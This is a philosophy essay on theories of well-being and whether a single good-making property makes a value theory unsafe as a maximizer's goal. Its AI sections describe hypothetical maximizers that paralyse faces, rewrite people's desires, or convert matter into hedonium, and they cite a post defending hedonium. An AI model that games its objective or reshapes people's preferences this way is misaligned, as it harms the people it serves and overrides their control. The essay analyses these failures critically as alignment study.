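# Whether one good-making property behind many goods brings back the failures of single-good theories

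## Well-being, lists of goods, and how maximizing one good fails

Well-being, or welfare, is what is good for a person in itself and not as a means to something else. Money is good for most people because of what they can do with it, while friendship, on most views, is good for a person even if it gets her nothing further. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, Roger Crisp uses a Vermeer painting to distinguish well-being from other kinds of value. The painting's serenity is a kind of goodness, but it is not good *for* the painting, though contemplating it may be good for us.

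A basic good is something that is good for a person in itself. Philosophers ask which things are basic goods for a person (the enumerative question) and why those things are good for them (the explanatory question). A philosopher may hold that knowledge, friendship and pleasure are all basic goods and that one property explains why each of them is good. This view looks safer than one on which only pleasure counts. We can judge how much safer more easily by imagining a very powerful agent with the theory as its goal than by looking at ordinary lives.

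### Three families of theory

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If one friend spends Saturday playing water polo and another spends it reading Shakespeare, a hedonist thinks each Saturday was good for the person exactly to the extent that it was pleasant. Jeremy Bentham, the classical utilitarian, thought the value of a pleasure depends mainly on its duration and intensity, which makes pleasure look like a quantity that one can add up across a life. A hedonist can still recommend friendship and learning, but only for the pleasure they bring.

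Desire theorists hold that what is good for us is getting what we want. On the standard version, which Heathwood (2014) sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the more strongly a person wants something, the more she benefits from getting it. She benefits only if it really happens, whether or not she feels satisfied. A woman who wants to write a great novel benefits if she writes one, but not if she only comes to believe that she has. Desire theorists disagree about how to evaluate a whole life. Summative theorists add up all the satisfied and frustrated desires in it, while global theorists look to the person's desires about her life as a whole.

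Objective list theorists hold that at least some things are good for a person whatever her attitude to them. Someone who learns how her father died may take no pleasure in it and may never have wanted to know, but if knowledge is on the list, learning it does her some good. Hedonists and desire theorists are usually monists, who accept one basic good, while list theorists are usually pluralists, who accept several. Some list theorists only list the goods, while others also name a good-making property, a property that makes the thing that has it good. For example, perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka hold that knowledge and the other goods are good for us because they perfect human nature.

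### The maximizer

A maximizer is an agent that picks whichever reachable outcome scores highest on its objective. No person is like this, but Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) illustrate the idea with a thought experiment in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. An unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years, when humanity must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will then enforce those principles throughout the universe until the end of time, and humanity will not be able to take them back. Muehlhauser and Helm call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told. It can reach its goals by methods that people would not foresee, and it follows its specification exactly, without common sense.

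Muehlhauser and Helm think that a sufficiently advanced AI would resemble the genie in both respects. They call it a "machine superoptimizer" rather than a "superintelligence" because people associate the word "intelligent" with modesty and honesty. A superoptimizer with the goal of making paperclips would be very good at making paperclips. Their superoptimizer is a future design whose utility function assigns values to states of the world, unlike the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which maximize a reward signal.

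A maximizing agent matters to the philosophy of well-being because it may choose outcomes unlike the familiar ones that shaped our judgements about pleasure, desire and the rest. People who want to be happy mostly see friends, work and read, as everyone else does, because pleasure in a human life comes largely from such things. (Hedonists have long observed that people get more pleasure when they do not aim at it directly.) Two objectives can therefore rank every familiar outcome in the same order but disagree about the best reachable one, which is the one a maximizer picks. *Complexity of value*, an explanatory article on AI alignment, frames the same worry as a problem of generalization. If value has no simple core, an AI that people have refined to do good things on problems A, B and C may do the wrong thing on a very different problem D. The article contrasts this with the search for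 truth, where a system that gets many different questions right has probably learned something that helps with new ones.

Nearly any sensible objective would agree with common sense in everyday cases, so such agreement is weak evidence for an objective, and strange cases are more informative.

### Four ways in which it goes wrong

The simplest failure is *omission*, in which the objective does not count some good and the maximizer gives it up. The standard case is Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974). A person can plug into it for the rest of her life and have whatever experiences she thinks most valuable or enjoyable, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. She will not know she is on the machine, and it will not break down. If pleasure is all that counts, plugging in seems to be the best thing she could do for herself. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake,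 because we want to do certain things and to be a certain way, and because the machine limits us to a reality that people have made.

Many anti-hedonists will still decline the experience machine even if it offers genuine choices and a virtual world that its users share. Hedonists have a better reply, which is that the belief that novels and peace matter apart from the pleasure they give may be useful without being true, because people who hold it lose themselves in what they do and so get more pleasure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crisp describes the result as a stand-off and objects to the habit of quickly dismissing hedonism on the basis of this case. That seems fair, since the machine does not refute hedonism, though it does show what a pleasure maximizer would give up.

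An objective that includes several goods may still leave one out. In *Fake Utility Functions*, an early essay on AI safety, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a superintelligence that wants everything for us that we want for ourselves, except control over our own lives. He notes that this is one of the oldest dystopias in fiction and cites Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands".

Suppose the objective counts something that really is good, and the agent only has to make as much of it as possible. The agent may then put its resources into the simplest thing that has the counted property. The best-known treatment of this problem is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers an AI with hedonism as its final goal. The AI might first turn matter into "computronium", matter in the best arrangement for computing, and run digital minds on it in states of euphoria. To save computation, it might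 then leave out memory, perception, language and planning, which are not essential to feeling pleasure, and perhaps keep only the reward circuitry. It might simulate that circuitry coarsely, without the finer detail of neurons, look up the results of common computations in a table instead of repeating them, and let many minds share most of their machinery. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium* page, Carl Shulman introduced the name "hedonium" for the product in a 2012 essay.

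What the AI would build depends on how its designers define pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm consider two definitions, neither of them silly. Some neuroscientists hold that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. An AI maximizing human pleasure in this sense could restructure our brains so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying immobile on the ground, gets the maximum gloss. On the second definition, pleasure is anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or a machine. The AI could then fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal set as high as possible. The experience machine at least leaves a person with a rich inner life, but under the second definition nobody would remain who could even imagine having written a novel.

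Some goods depend partly on what the person is like, so an agent can also raise a person's score by changing the person. With desires, an agent can change the world to fit what people want, or change what people want to fit the world. The second option is *changing the standard*. Derek Parfit described a small-scale version, in which he offers to inject someone with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on she will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which she can satisfy at once because he will supply as much of the drug as she needs. The drug gives her no pleasure, though going without it would make her suffer. On a summative theory, her life goes better, since she gains a satisfied desire every morning and we can suppose that these gains outweigh her frustrated wish not to be an addict. Parfit believed that few people would take the offer.

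Some desire theorists answer by counting only the desires that a person wants to have, but unreflective people and animals have no desires about their desires, and it is hard to believe that nothing can be good for them. Parfit preferred to count only desires about one's life as a whole or some large part of it, which raises a similar problem for people who have no such desires. Heathwood mentions the option of counting a desire only if the person finds its object truly appealing and is not just disposed to pursue it. That may well solve the problem of the addict, but it is less clear that it solves the problem of a maximizer, since an agent that can install a craving can presumably install a genuine liking as well.

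Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, puts numbers on the large-scale version. Suppose that a programmer gives an AI the principle "Do what I want", and that its utility function scores outcomes like this:

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | 60 |

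The scores match the quantity of the wanted thing multiplied by the strength of the desire, where a weak desire counts as 1 and a strong one as 2. If the programmer starts out weakly wanting X, and X is hard to get, the AI does best by making her strongly want Y and then supplying a great deal of it. Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable.

Yudkowsky argues that one cannot patch this. If one caps the score, the AI still has reason to make the programmer want something it can obtain with near certainty. If one forbids the AI to modify her, it cannot talk to her, because talking to people modifies them. Bostrom's patches for other goals also fail. An AI with the goal "make us smile" might paralyse our faces. If its designers rule out interference with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them, as IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technology,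 recounts the example. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested a more principled repair, which is to hold the programmer's desires fixed and let only the quantities vary. This stops the AI from directly raising its score by changing what she wants. But it also means that nothing she comes to want later counts, and people often come to want new things for good reasons.

Muehlhauser and Helm give two further reasons to expect an agent that maximizes total satisfaction to change people's preferences. People have incoherent preferences, and no world can satisfy an incoherent set, so the agent can increase satisfaction by rewriting them. People also want things that conflict with what others want, and the agent could remove the conflict by giving everyone the same harmless desire, such as to lie quietly on the ground.

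In the last case, Crisp asks the reader to imagine being a soul in a queue in heaven, choosing between two lives. One is a very fulfilling human life of eighty years. The other is the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels some very low-level pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. If only the duration and intensity of pleasure matter, then some length of oyster life must be better than the human life. Suppose the human life contains *h* units of pleasure a year, and the oyster's life a much smaller amount *e*. The human life is worth 80*h*, and an oyster life of *T* years is worth *eT*. For any *e* above zero, the oyster's life is worth more once *T* exceeds 80*h*/*e*. If the oyster's pleasure is a millionth as intense as the human's, its life is better once it lasts more than eighty million years.

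Many people say they would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length. But if well-being is just total pleasure, a long enough oyster life is better, because enough of the same property can make up for any loss. This is called *full substitution*. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by holding that some pleasures are better in quality, so that no amount of the lower kind equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. His critics have long replied that if something other than pleasantness makes a pleasure better, Mill has stopped being a hedonist. Other hedonists accept the conclusion about the oyster.

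Whether one good can fully substitute for another depends less on how many goods a theory lists than on how it combines them. If we treat friendship and pleasure as basic goods, give each a weight, and add them without limit, then enough pleasure makes up for a life without a single friend.

### The argument in AI safety

Yudkowsky wrote his 2007 essay against people who believed they had found the one simple utility function a superintelligence needs. His example is someone who proposes "complexity". When asked about a mother's love for her children, this person answers that the superintelligence will see how complex the relationship is and therefore encourage it. Yudkowsky has two replies. First, a real maximizer of complexity would check whether anything else was more complex than a parent's relation to a child, instead of stopping once it noticed that the relation was complex. Second,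 the answer has the justification backwards. If a person defends complexity by pointing out that it leads to parental love, then parental love is what she values. To show that she values complexity, she would have to say that parental love matters only because it raises complexity.

Both replies apply with little change to a philosopher who says that one property explains why friendship, knowledge and pleasure are good. Even if friendship has the property, we have to ask what else has more of it, and whether friendship would still matter without it.

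The essay is less convincing as a proof that no simple objective could ever work. Yudkowsky compares compressing human morality into a simple utility function to compressing a large computer file into ten bits, but this analogy assumes that human values are as various as they look. His later conference paper, Yudkowsky (2011), *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, is more measured. In it he argues that the problem of building a safe superintelligence is solvable, though not simply, and recommends that the system learn human values in detail and inherit them. Muehlhauser and Helm do not give up on unified theories either. After showing what a maximizer of desire satisfaction might do, they still recommend ideal preference theories, which are refined theories related to the desire view, as a promising place to start.

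Bostrom uses happiness as his example of a value that a programmer might want an AI to promote, and adds in passing that similar issues would arise for justice, freedom, glory, human rights, democracy, ecological balance or self-development. Self-development is close to what perfectionists say makes things good for us, so Bostrom names at least one candidate for a unifying property (one that is supposed to explain every good on a list), though he does not work it out in that passage.

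More recently, Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-run future could be, restates the argument without the genie. It has a section on the fragility of an ideal future and another on value as the product of factors. Suppose that the value of a future depends on five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If all five are one half, their average is one half, but their product is about 0.03. If four are perfect and the fifth is zero, the average is 0.8 but the product is zero. So if value is a product, omitting even one good is a disaster, because no quantity of the others can substitute for it. Value may not behave like a product, though. It is not obvious that a life without any aesthetic appreciation, for example, is worth nothing.

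Some people do not see these outcomes as failures. *Hedonium is AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends converting the universe into the densest possible packing of positive valence, meaning happiness in its highest form. This could be, for example, a universe full of devices that simulate an enlightened monk at peak bliss. The post accepts that a pleasure maximizer would do this but denies that we should mind. This position is consistent, and the cases above cannot persuade someone who holds it to give it up, since they all depend on the outcome seeming like a loss.

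A list theorist cannot give this reply, though. She put friendship and knowledge on her list because she thinks pleasure is not enough, so on her view a universe of hedonium is missing something good. She also seems better protected than the hedonist, because a maximizer whose objective includes friendship and knowledge has reason to keep them. But suppose she also says that friendship, knowledge and pleasure are all good because of one property they share. Then a powerful agent could again pursue a single thing, and perhaps bring it about without friends or knowledge. Does a list still avoid these failures if one property makes everything on it good?

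## Does the theory name one good-making property?

A maximizer can pursue a theory's good-making property only if the theory has one. To test a theory of well-being, we should therefore first ask its defenders what is good for a person and why, and see whether they give one reason or several. We need their reasons as well as their list of goods, because two philosophers can accept the same list and explain it differently, and a third can accept it and think that nothing explains it.

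### What is good and why it is good

Roger Crisp separated the enumerative question from the explanatory question in *Reasons and the Good* (2006). Frugé reports in *Structuring Wellbeing* that, for Crisp, an answer to the first lists the goods, and an answer to the second gives the "good-for-making" properties that all of them have.

Even people who agree that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us can disagree about what makes it good. One might think that pleasure is good because it is pleasant, and another that it is good because people want it. Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, adds that someone could think pleasure is good because it is objectively valuable, or because Dionysus made it so. All these people are hedonists about what is good, but only the first thinks that pleasantness is what makes it good, so we can't tell from the label "hedonist" which good-making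 property someone has in mind.

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, uses Crisp's distinction to sort the theories. He thinks hedonists and list theorists tell us which things are good for a person, while desire theorists tell us why things are good for her. On this view, hedonism is a list with one item. Hedonists believe pleasure benefits even an ascetic who avoids it for fear of angering his god, just as list theorists believe knowledge benefits someone who has no interest in it.

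If desire theorists have a list too, it consists of all and only the things that fulfil the person's desires. Fletcher calls this supposed list a "spare wheel", because once we know that things are good for her because they fulfil her desires, we learn nothing new from it. If we were also told that she wants only knowledge, we would learn something, but we would learn it only from the claim about what she wants.

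He also offers a parallel from ethics. The Ten Commandments list wrong actions, while divine command theorists try to explain what makes actions wrong, namely that God forbids them. Nobody thinks it would help to treat divine command theory as one more list of wrong actions. Similarly, philosophers who study reasons for action already treat desire theories as explanations of why people have the reasons they have.

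Fletcher points out that someone can have a list and no explanation of it. A hedonist might hold that pleasure alone is good for us and that this is a fundamental fact, not explained by our desires, the human function, or anything else. Other theorists give both a list and an explanation, as Aristotle did when he listed the parts of a good human life and tied them to the human function. List theorists do not have to do this, and Fletcher thinks it a plain mistake to suppose that they do.

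The six goods on Fletcher's own list are achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and each requires some positive attitude on the person's part. Friends are fond of each other, for example, and someone who achieves something must have been aiming at it. Fletcher uses this shared feature to answer the worry that a list theorist could call a life good for a person when nothing in it engages her. But he denies that the attitudes make the six things good. He thinks they are only necessary ingredients of the goods, whereas subjectivists think that a person's desire for something makes it good for her.

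A property shared by every good on a list unifies them only if the theorist also thinks the goods are good because of it. An engineer who read Fletcher's list, noticed the positive attitudes, and built an agent to produce as many of them as possible would have misread him.

### Woodard's sixteen combinations

Woodard thinks that a desire theory can be a list. "Whatever Smith desires" is a short, if not very informative, way of listing what is good for Smith, and someone who accepts it need not think that Smith's desires explain why these things are good. They might say instead that Smith fulfils her nature as an autonomous agent by forming and satisfying desires, and that doing so is objectively valuable. Woodard therefore classifies answers to the question of what is good for someone separately from answers to the question of why it is good.

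Woodard divides answers to the enumerative question by two requirements. Under the *experience requirement*, only a person's own experiences can be good for her in themselves. Under the *desire requirement*, only the satisfaction of desires can be, where these are her actual desires or some suitably related set, such as those she would have if she knew more. Hedonists who think that a pleasure is an experience one wants to be having accept both requirements, while those who think that pleasures are pleasures because of how they feel accept only the experience requirement. Most desire theorists accept only the desire requirement, because a person may get what she wants without ever finding out. Most list theorists accept neither, and Woodard groups them with people who think that different things are good for different individuals.

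Answers to the explanatory question also fall into four kinds:

- *No-answer* theorists think that there is no true, general and informative answer. T. M. Scanlon seems to hold this view.
- *Subjective* theorists explain why things are good for a person entirely in terms of her attitudes.
- *Objective* theorists appeal to objective values, perhaps together with other things.
- *Naturalist* theorists appeal to something other than attitudes alone and do not mention objective values. They might cite facts about biological function, for example.

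This makes sixteen combinations, though Woodard does not claim that all of them are attractive. His treatment of Mill shows why it helps to keep the questions separate. Critics say that Mill's higher pleasures make him no longer a hedonist. Woodard replies that a hedonist's list can distinguish between pleasures, and that a problem arises only if we combine Mill's list with a subjective explanation. Mill thought that the higher pleasures were better whether or not the person agreed, and it is hard to see how her attitudes alone could explain that. An objective explanation would fit much better.

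Twelve of the sixteen combinations include a general explanation of why the goods are good, and an objective list can go with any of the four kinds of explanation. So a list theorist may still face the problem in the last section, depending on how she explains why the goods on her list are good.

Woodard observes that philosophers usually put "friendship" on their lists of goods, though it seems more natural to say that my particular friendships are good for me. He suspects that we use the abstract word because we confuse the question of what is good for us with the question of why it is good. "Friendship" looks like the name of a good, but it may already be part of an explanation of why a particular friendship is good.

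### Why this friendship is good and why friendship is

Eden Lin goes further and rejects Fletcher's division of theories. As Lin (2021) recalls in *Philosopher Spotlight*, he argued in a 2017 paper that hedonism, desire theory and objective list theories are all both enumerative and explanatory. Prinzing's *Explanatory perfectionism* accepts this argument and quotes its central claim that each of these theories lists some good-making properties and uses them to explain why certain facts, and not others, are basically good for you.

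We can see what Lin means from how he states the theories in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*. Hedonists, he writes, count something as basically good for you "if and only if and because" it is one of your pleasures. "If and only if" tells us which things are good, and "because" tells us why. He states the desire theory in the same form, replacing "it is one of your pleasures" with "it is something you desire and it obtains". We could also put Fletcher's list in this form, using six clauses. For example, your friendship with Ann is good for you because it is a friendship, and your finishing the marathon because it is an achievement.

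I do not think that Fletcher and Lin disagree as much as it first appears.

 

Fletcher asks why pleasure in general is good for us, and observes that hedonists have no informative answer. Lin asks why a particular pleasure is good for us, and hedonists can answer that it is good because it is a pleasure. We can accept both points if we distinguish the goodness of a particular thing from the goodness of its kind.

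Prinzing builds his own theory on this separation. Suppose a prestigious journal publishes a philosopher's paper, and this is good for her. A hedonist will say it is good for her because it pleases her, a desire theorist because she wanted it, and many list theorists because it is an achievement. We can then ask why being an achievement makes something good for a person. Prinzing thinks defenders of all three theories usually stop at their first explanation, but could go further by appealing to human nature. Achievement might be good for us because succeeding in our goals fulfils our nature as agents.

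Prinzing argues that human nature should come in only at this further step. If someone asks why the publication was good for the philosopher, "because it fulfilled her nature" is an odd and unhelpful reply. It starts to make sense once we add that writing the paper took skilful use of her intellect, and that using her intellect skilfully fulfils her nature. He adds that hedonists and desire theorists can take the same step. A hedonist can say that we are fundamentally subjects of experience, who do well by having good experiences, and a desire theorist can say that we are desirers, who do well when our desires are satisfied.

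A list theorist who believes in a unifying property may therefore accept two explanations at once:

- This friendship is good for you because it is a friendship.
- Being a friendship makes things good for you because friendship has the unifying property.

Does it follow that this friendship is good for you because it has the unifying property? An agent that pursues whatever makes particular things good will treat the theory very differently depending on the answer.

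Explanations of this kind sometimes also explain the particular case and sometimes do not. Prinzing compares his question with asking why a liquid boils at 100°C. It does so because it is water, and we can then ask why water boils at that temperature. The answer has to do with how strongly water molecules attract one another. That answer also explains the particular case, since the attraction between the molecules in this kettle is why the water in it boils at 100°C. We should also expect another liquid to boil at about the same temperature if its molecules attracted one another equally strongly.

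Frugé discusses cases that work differently. A seven-storey building may be illegal because of its height if the local law allows no more than five storeys. The law is a fact about the town rather than a feature of the building, and it does not make a seven-deck ship in the harbour illegal. Frugé says that the height *grounds* the illegality and that the law is the *connection* between them. He thinks that theories of well-being need both grounds and connections. On his own theory, a thing is good for a person only if she values it, but her valuing it is usually not part of the good. If she values knowledge, the knowledge itself is what is good for her, and her valuing it is the connection, as the law is in the building case.

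A list theorist who says that human nature explains her list could mean one of two things. She could mean that someone's friendship is good because it fulfils that person's nature, just as water boils because of what its own molecules are doing. Or she could mean that the friendship is good because it is a friendship, and that facts about human nature explain why friendship is on the list, just as the law explains why a building's features make it illegal.

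To find out how a theorist uses her unifying property, we can ask her about an unusual friendship. Suppose she says that friendship fulfils our nature because friends develop each other's capacity for sympathy, but two people have a real and loyal friendship that has never developed anyone's capacities. If she says that their friendship is not good for them, she is using the property to judge each case. If she says that it is good for them anyway, because it is a friendship, she is using the property only to explain why friendship is on the list. Prinzing's remark that the publication itself fulfils the author's nature, because of the skill it took, suggests that he would judge case by case.

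### When a list counts as one good

Most philosophers distinguish monism from pluralism by counting goods, at least to a first approximation. For example, Lin (2014), in *Pluralism about Well‐Being*, defines pluralism as the view that there is more than one basic good or more than one basic bad. In a later chapter, *Monism and pluralism*, Lin (2015) counts explanations instead. He proposes that monists affirm, and pluralists deny, that whenever two particular things are basically good for you, the explanation of their goodness is the same.

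If the unifying property explains why each particular thing is good, a theory with a long list of goods is monist on this criterion. Your friendship with Ann and your knowledge of Greek would both be good for you because they fulfil your nature. Friendship might then not even be a basic good. Lin holds, in a passage Frugé quotes, that a kind of thing is a basic kind of good only if its members are good because they belong to that kind. If friendships are good because they fulfil human nature, the basic good is the fulfilment of human nature, and the list gives examples of it.

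If the property only explains why friendship and knowledge are on the list of goods, the theory is still pluralist. Your friendship and your knowledge are good for different reasons, one because it is a friendship and the other because it is knowledge, even though the same fact about human nature explains why both are on the list. Frugé describes his own theory this way, as pluralist about grounds and monist about connections.

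This second result depends on taking "the explanation" to mean the nearest explanation. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, prefers the deepest one. He starts by asking how to count kinds of goods. The pleasure of coffee and the pleasure of finishing a logic proof are different kinds of thing, so why is hedonism not a form of pluralism? And if someone thinks pleasure and knowledge are both good, why can't she say that only one kind of thing is good, namely "pleasure or knowledge"?

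Heathwood answers by looking at what makes the things good. The coffee was good for him because it was a pleasure. That it was a pleasure of taste adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, on a theory that lists pleasure and knowledge, the pleasure is good because it is a pleasure, and its being "either a pleasure or a piece of knowledge" explains nothing more. He concludes that someone who lists several human perfections, and thinks each is good because it is a human perfection, is a monist. In a truly pluralist theory, each good is typically its own good-maker.

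On this criterion, a list with a unifying property looks monist whether the deeper fact is a feature of the particular goods or lies behind the list, although Heathwood does not discuss the second case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Value Pluralism* comes close to his view when it describes pluralists as people who think that the several values do not reduce to one another or to a "supervalue".

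Heathwood's criterion also explains why list theorists feel pressure to name a unifying property. Critics such as Ben Bradley ask why these things are on the list and not others. If the theorist gives a criterion for getting on the list, she has identified the one thing that makes the goods good, and Heathwood thinks this turns her theory into a form of monism. If she has no criterion, her list seems arbitrary. He regards this as a real but not decisive drawback of pluralism, and he notes that we can also ask a hedonist why only pleasure is on the list. Fletcher makes the same reply and adds that all explanation stops somewhere.

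Frugé's structure offers list theorists an attractive way out, since it gives them a criterion for the list and keeps several independent goods. It does more than relocate the monism, as the friendship that develops no one's capacities shows. A theorist who uses human nature to explain what belongs on the list and one who uses it to explain why each particular good is good disagree about whether that friendship is good for anyone.

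We also should not assume that all goods must share a unifying property. L. W. Sumner requires that a theory of welfare give one account of what it is to benefit from something, however many sources of benefit there are. Frugé objects that this rules out some theories by stipulation. Steven Wall and David Sobel, for instance, think that some things are objectively good for a person while others are good for her because of her attitudes. Their view may be false, but it still counts as a theory of welfare.

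### Sorting four theories

The table applies this to four theories. If Lin's criterion refers to the nearest explanation, the relevant one is in the column on particular goods.

| Theory | What is good for a person | Why a particular good is good | Why that makes it good | Monist or pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure | It is a pleasure | Often no answer; possibly that we are subjects of experience | Monist |
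| Desire theory | Whatever she wants and gets | She wants it | Often no answer; possibly that we are desirers | Monist |
| Fletcher's list | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue | It is an achievement, or a friendship, and so on | He offers no answer | Pluralist |
| A list explained by human nature | For example health, happiness, success in one's goals, close relationships | It is a close relationship, and so on; or it fulfils her nature | These things fulfil human nature | Pluralist if the particular good is good as a relationship; monist if it is good as a fulfilment of her nature |

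The examples in the last row come from Prinzing, who favours a list of this sort. He thinks that health is good for us because we are organisms, happiness because we are emotional beings, success in our goals because we are rational agents, and close relationships because we are social beings. Someone could doubt that "fulfils our nature" is one property here. It may be shorthand for "fulfils us as organisms, or as emotional beings, or as agents, or as social beings", in which case it unifies the list no better than "pleasure or knowledge" does. Prinzing reads Antti Kauppinen's theory in a similar way. Kauppinen holds that happiness is the good of experiencers and meaning the good of agents, and that we are both.

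It seems to me that the best check is whether the theorist can describe the property to someone who has not seen the list.

 

The good-making property explains something if the theorist can describe it without going through the items on her list, and a listener could then work out what belongs there. If she can describe it only by going through the items, it is just a name for the list. A theory of human nature that was independent of our views about well-being would pass this test. Prinzing hopes for one because he wants to use claims about our nature to decide between theories of well-being.

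The table leaves out what is bad for people. Under Lin's 2014 definition, someone who believes in one basic good and two basic bads is a pluralist. Fletcher says his list is only half a theory because it leaves out bads, and Prinzing mentions the worry that failing to fulfil one's nature might only be an absence of good, whereas agony is surely something worse. So a theorist with a single property behind all her goods may need another for her bads, and an agent with her theory as its objective would then need both.

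### What the label leaves open

It would be convenient if monist theories led to the four failures and pluralist theories avoided them, but neither half is true.

Full substitution is the clearest case. Heathwood's account presumably makes Mill a monist, because Mill holds that intellectual and sensory pleasures are both good as pleasures. Yet Mill's doctrine of higher pleasures was meant to rule out full substitution. Pluralists, by contrast, often allow substitution. Heathwood describes the ordinary pluralist view as holding that understanding and pleasure are different things with the same kind of value, in larger or smaller amounts. Suppose a day lying on a beach would be better for you overall than a day discussing philosophy. If you chose the beach, you might still regret missing the philosophy, and some pluralists take this as evidence that the pleasure did not make up for the lost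 understanding. Heathwood replies that a hedonist could also regret missing the pleasures of philosophy, which are quite unlike those of the beach, so the regret does not favour pluralism over monism.

To rule out such trade-offs, a theorist might become what Heathwood calls a radical pluralist and hold that each good has its own kind of value, with no common measure. That view has trouble with easy comparisons, such as that understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is better for you than enjoying one lick of a lollipop. Fletcher takes no position on any of this. He says that someone could accept his six goods and hold either that enough of any one is sufficient for a good life, or that some are necessary however much a person has of the rest. Both versions are pluralist, but an agent that accepted the first might end every friendship in exchange for more pleasure, whereas the second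 could rule this out.

A powerful agent could also change the standard under a theory that counts as pluralist. On Frugé's theory, a person can have many different goods, and each particular good is good as knowledge or as friendship, but what connects these things to her well-being is that she values them. The agent could teach her to value something easy to supply and then supply it, as Yudkowsky's AI does with the programmer who ends up wanting iron atoms. Frugé does not discuss such an agent, but he counts only what a person "really" values, which excludes valuing that rests on false beliefs or failures of rationality. This would block some of the manipulation, but it may not block all of it, since a person could come to value counting blades of grass without believing anything false.

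Calling a theory monist means that one property makes every good on its list good. It leaves open what else has that property, so the label alone doesn't show whether the theory omits goods or favours producing simple substitutes for them. If only friendship, knowledge and the other familiar goods could fulfil human nature, an agent that maximized that fulfilment would still have to produce friendship and knowledge. If something much simpler could fulfil it, the agent would have no reason to produce them.

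## Does the explanation change what a maximizer would do?

Suppose Nora and Hugh both think the basic goods are knowledge, friendship and pleasure. Nora thinks nothing further explains why they are good, while Hugh thinks all three are good because they fulfil human nature. Despite this disagreement, a maximizer with Hugh's theory as its objective might do the same things as one with Nora's. Whether it would depends on how the two theories rank the outcomes it can reach.

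### Theories that rank outcomes alike

Two theories rank outcomes alike if, for any two reachable outcomes *x* and *y*, *x* is at least as good as *y* on one theory exactly when it is at least as good on the other. Theories that rank all reachable outcomes alike direct a maximizer alike, and the proof is short. Let *x* be a best outcome on Nora's theory, so that *x* is at least as good as every reachable *y*. If Hugh's theory ranks outcomes the same way, *x* is at least as good as every reachable *y* on his theory too, so it is also a best outcome there. The same reasoning runs from Hugh's theory back to Nora's. The two theories therefore have the same best outcomes, and a maximizer picks one of those. (If several tie, it needs some way to break the tie, but neither theory supplies one.)

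Nothing in the proof mentions why anything is good, so Hugh's explanation can affect a maximizer only by changing the ranking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry gives a parallel from ethics, in which two groups of utilitarians approve of the same acts for different reasons. Some think an act is right because no alternative has a better outcome, meaning a greater balance of pleasure over pain. Others, such as William Paley, think it is right because God wills it, and that God, being perfectly good, wills us to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jamie Dreier has argued that if two moral theories agree in every possible world, they are one theory in two notations, as 100°C and 212°F are one temperature. These two theories do not meet that condition, though. If it turned out that God willed us to torture children for fun, Paley's followers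 would have to conclude that we should, and the other utilitarians would not.

*On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2018) gives a deliberately silly example of the same kind. Someone believes that a thing is good for you if and only if the actor William Shatner wants it for you, and Shatner happens to want each of us to have exactly what we want. This "Shatner-satisfactionism" gives the same verdicts as the desire theory about what is good for everybody, but only the desire theory is remotely plausible. Van Weelden uses the example to argue that philosophers should care about explanations as well as verdicts.

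A maximizer would soon find where Shatner-satisfactionism and the desire theory differ, because it could change what Shatner wants, and that is much easier than satisfying billions of people. If it got him to want everyone to have plenty of iron atoms nearby, it would do very well by Shatner-satisfactionism and achieve nothing by the desire theory. To guide a maximizer in the same way, two theories therefore have to agree about everything it could bring about, including things only a maximizer would think of doing.

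Van Weelden mainly discusses a subtler disagreement among desire theorists. Suppose Evangeline wants to meet Shatner, and does. On the *object view*, the meeting is good for her and her desire makes it good. On the *combo view*, what is good for her is the combination of wanting the meeting and having it. Van Weelden grants that the two views may imply the same level of well-being for everyone, while differing over which things are good for people and why. If they do, a maximizer of well-being would act the same way on either view.

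In a footnote, however, Van Weelden records a reviewer's suggestion that the views might agree about all the well-being people actually have but disagree about prospects that never come about. Van Weelden doubts that this helps the combo view, but it matters for a maximizer, because all the options a maximizer compares are still prospects. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI could get the programmer to want Y instead of X. Thirty units of Y score 60 by the wants she would have after the change and 0 by the wants she has now. Someone who holds the object view could judge prospects by either set of wants, and which set they use determines whether the AI has a reason to change her.

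Two theories can agree about every sure outcome and disagree about gambles, which an agent has to compare when it does not know exactly what its actions will lead to. Suppose one theory gives each outcome a positive score, and another gives it the square of that score. They always agree about which of two outcomes is better. But suppose the choice is between a sure score of 60 and a coin toss between 80 and 30, as scored by the first theory. The coin toss averages 55, so the first theory ranks the sure thing higher. The second theory gives the sure thing 3,600 and the coin toss an average of 3,650, so it ranks the gamble higher. To give a maximizer of expected score the same guidance under uncertainty, the theories therefore have to agree about how much better some outcomes are than others, as well as which are better.

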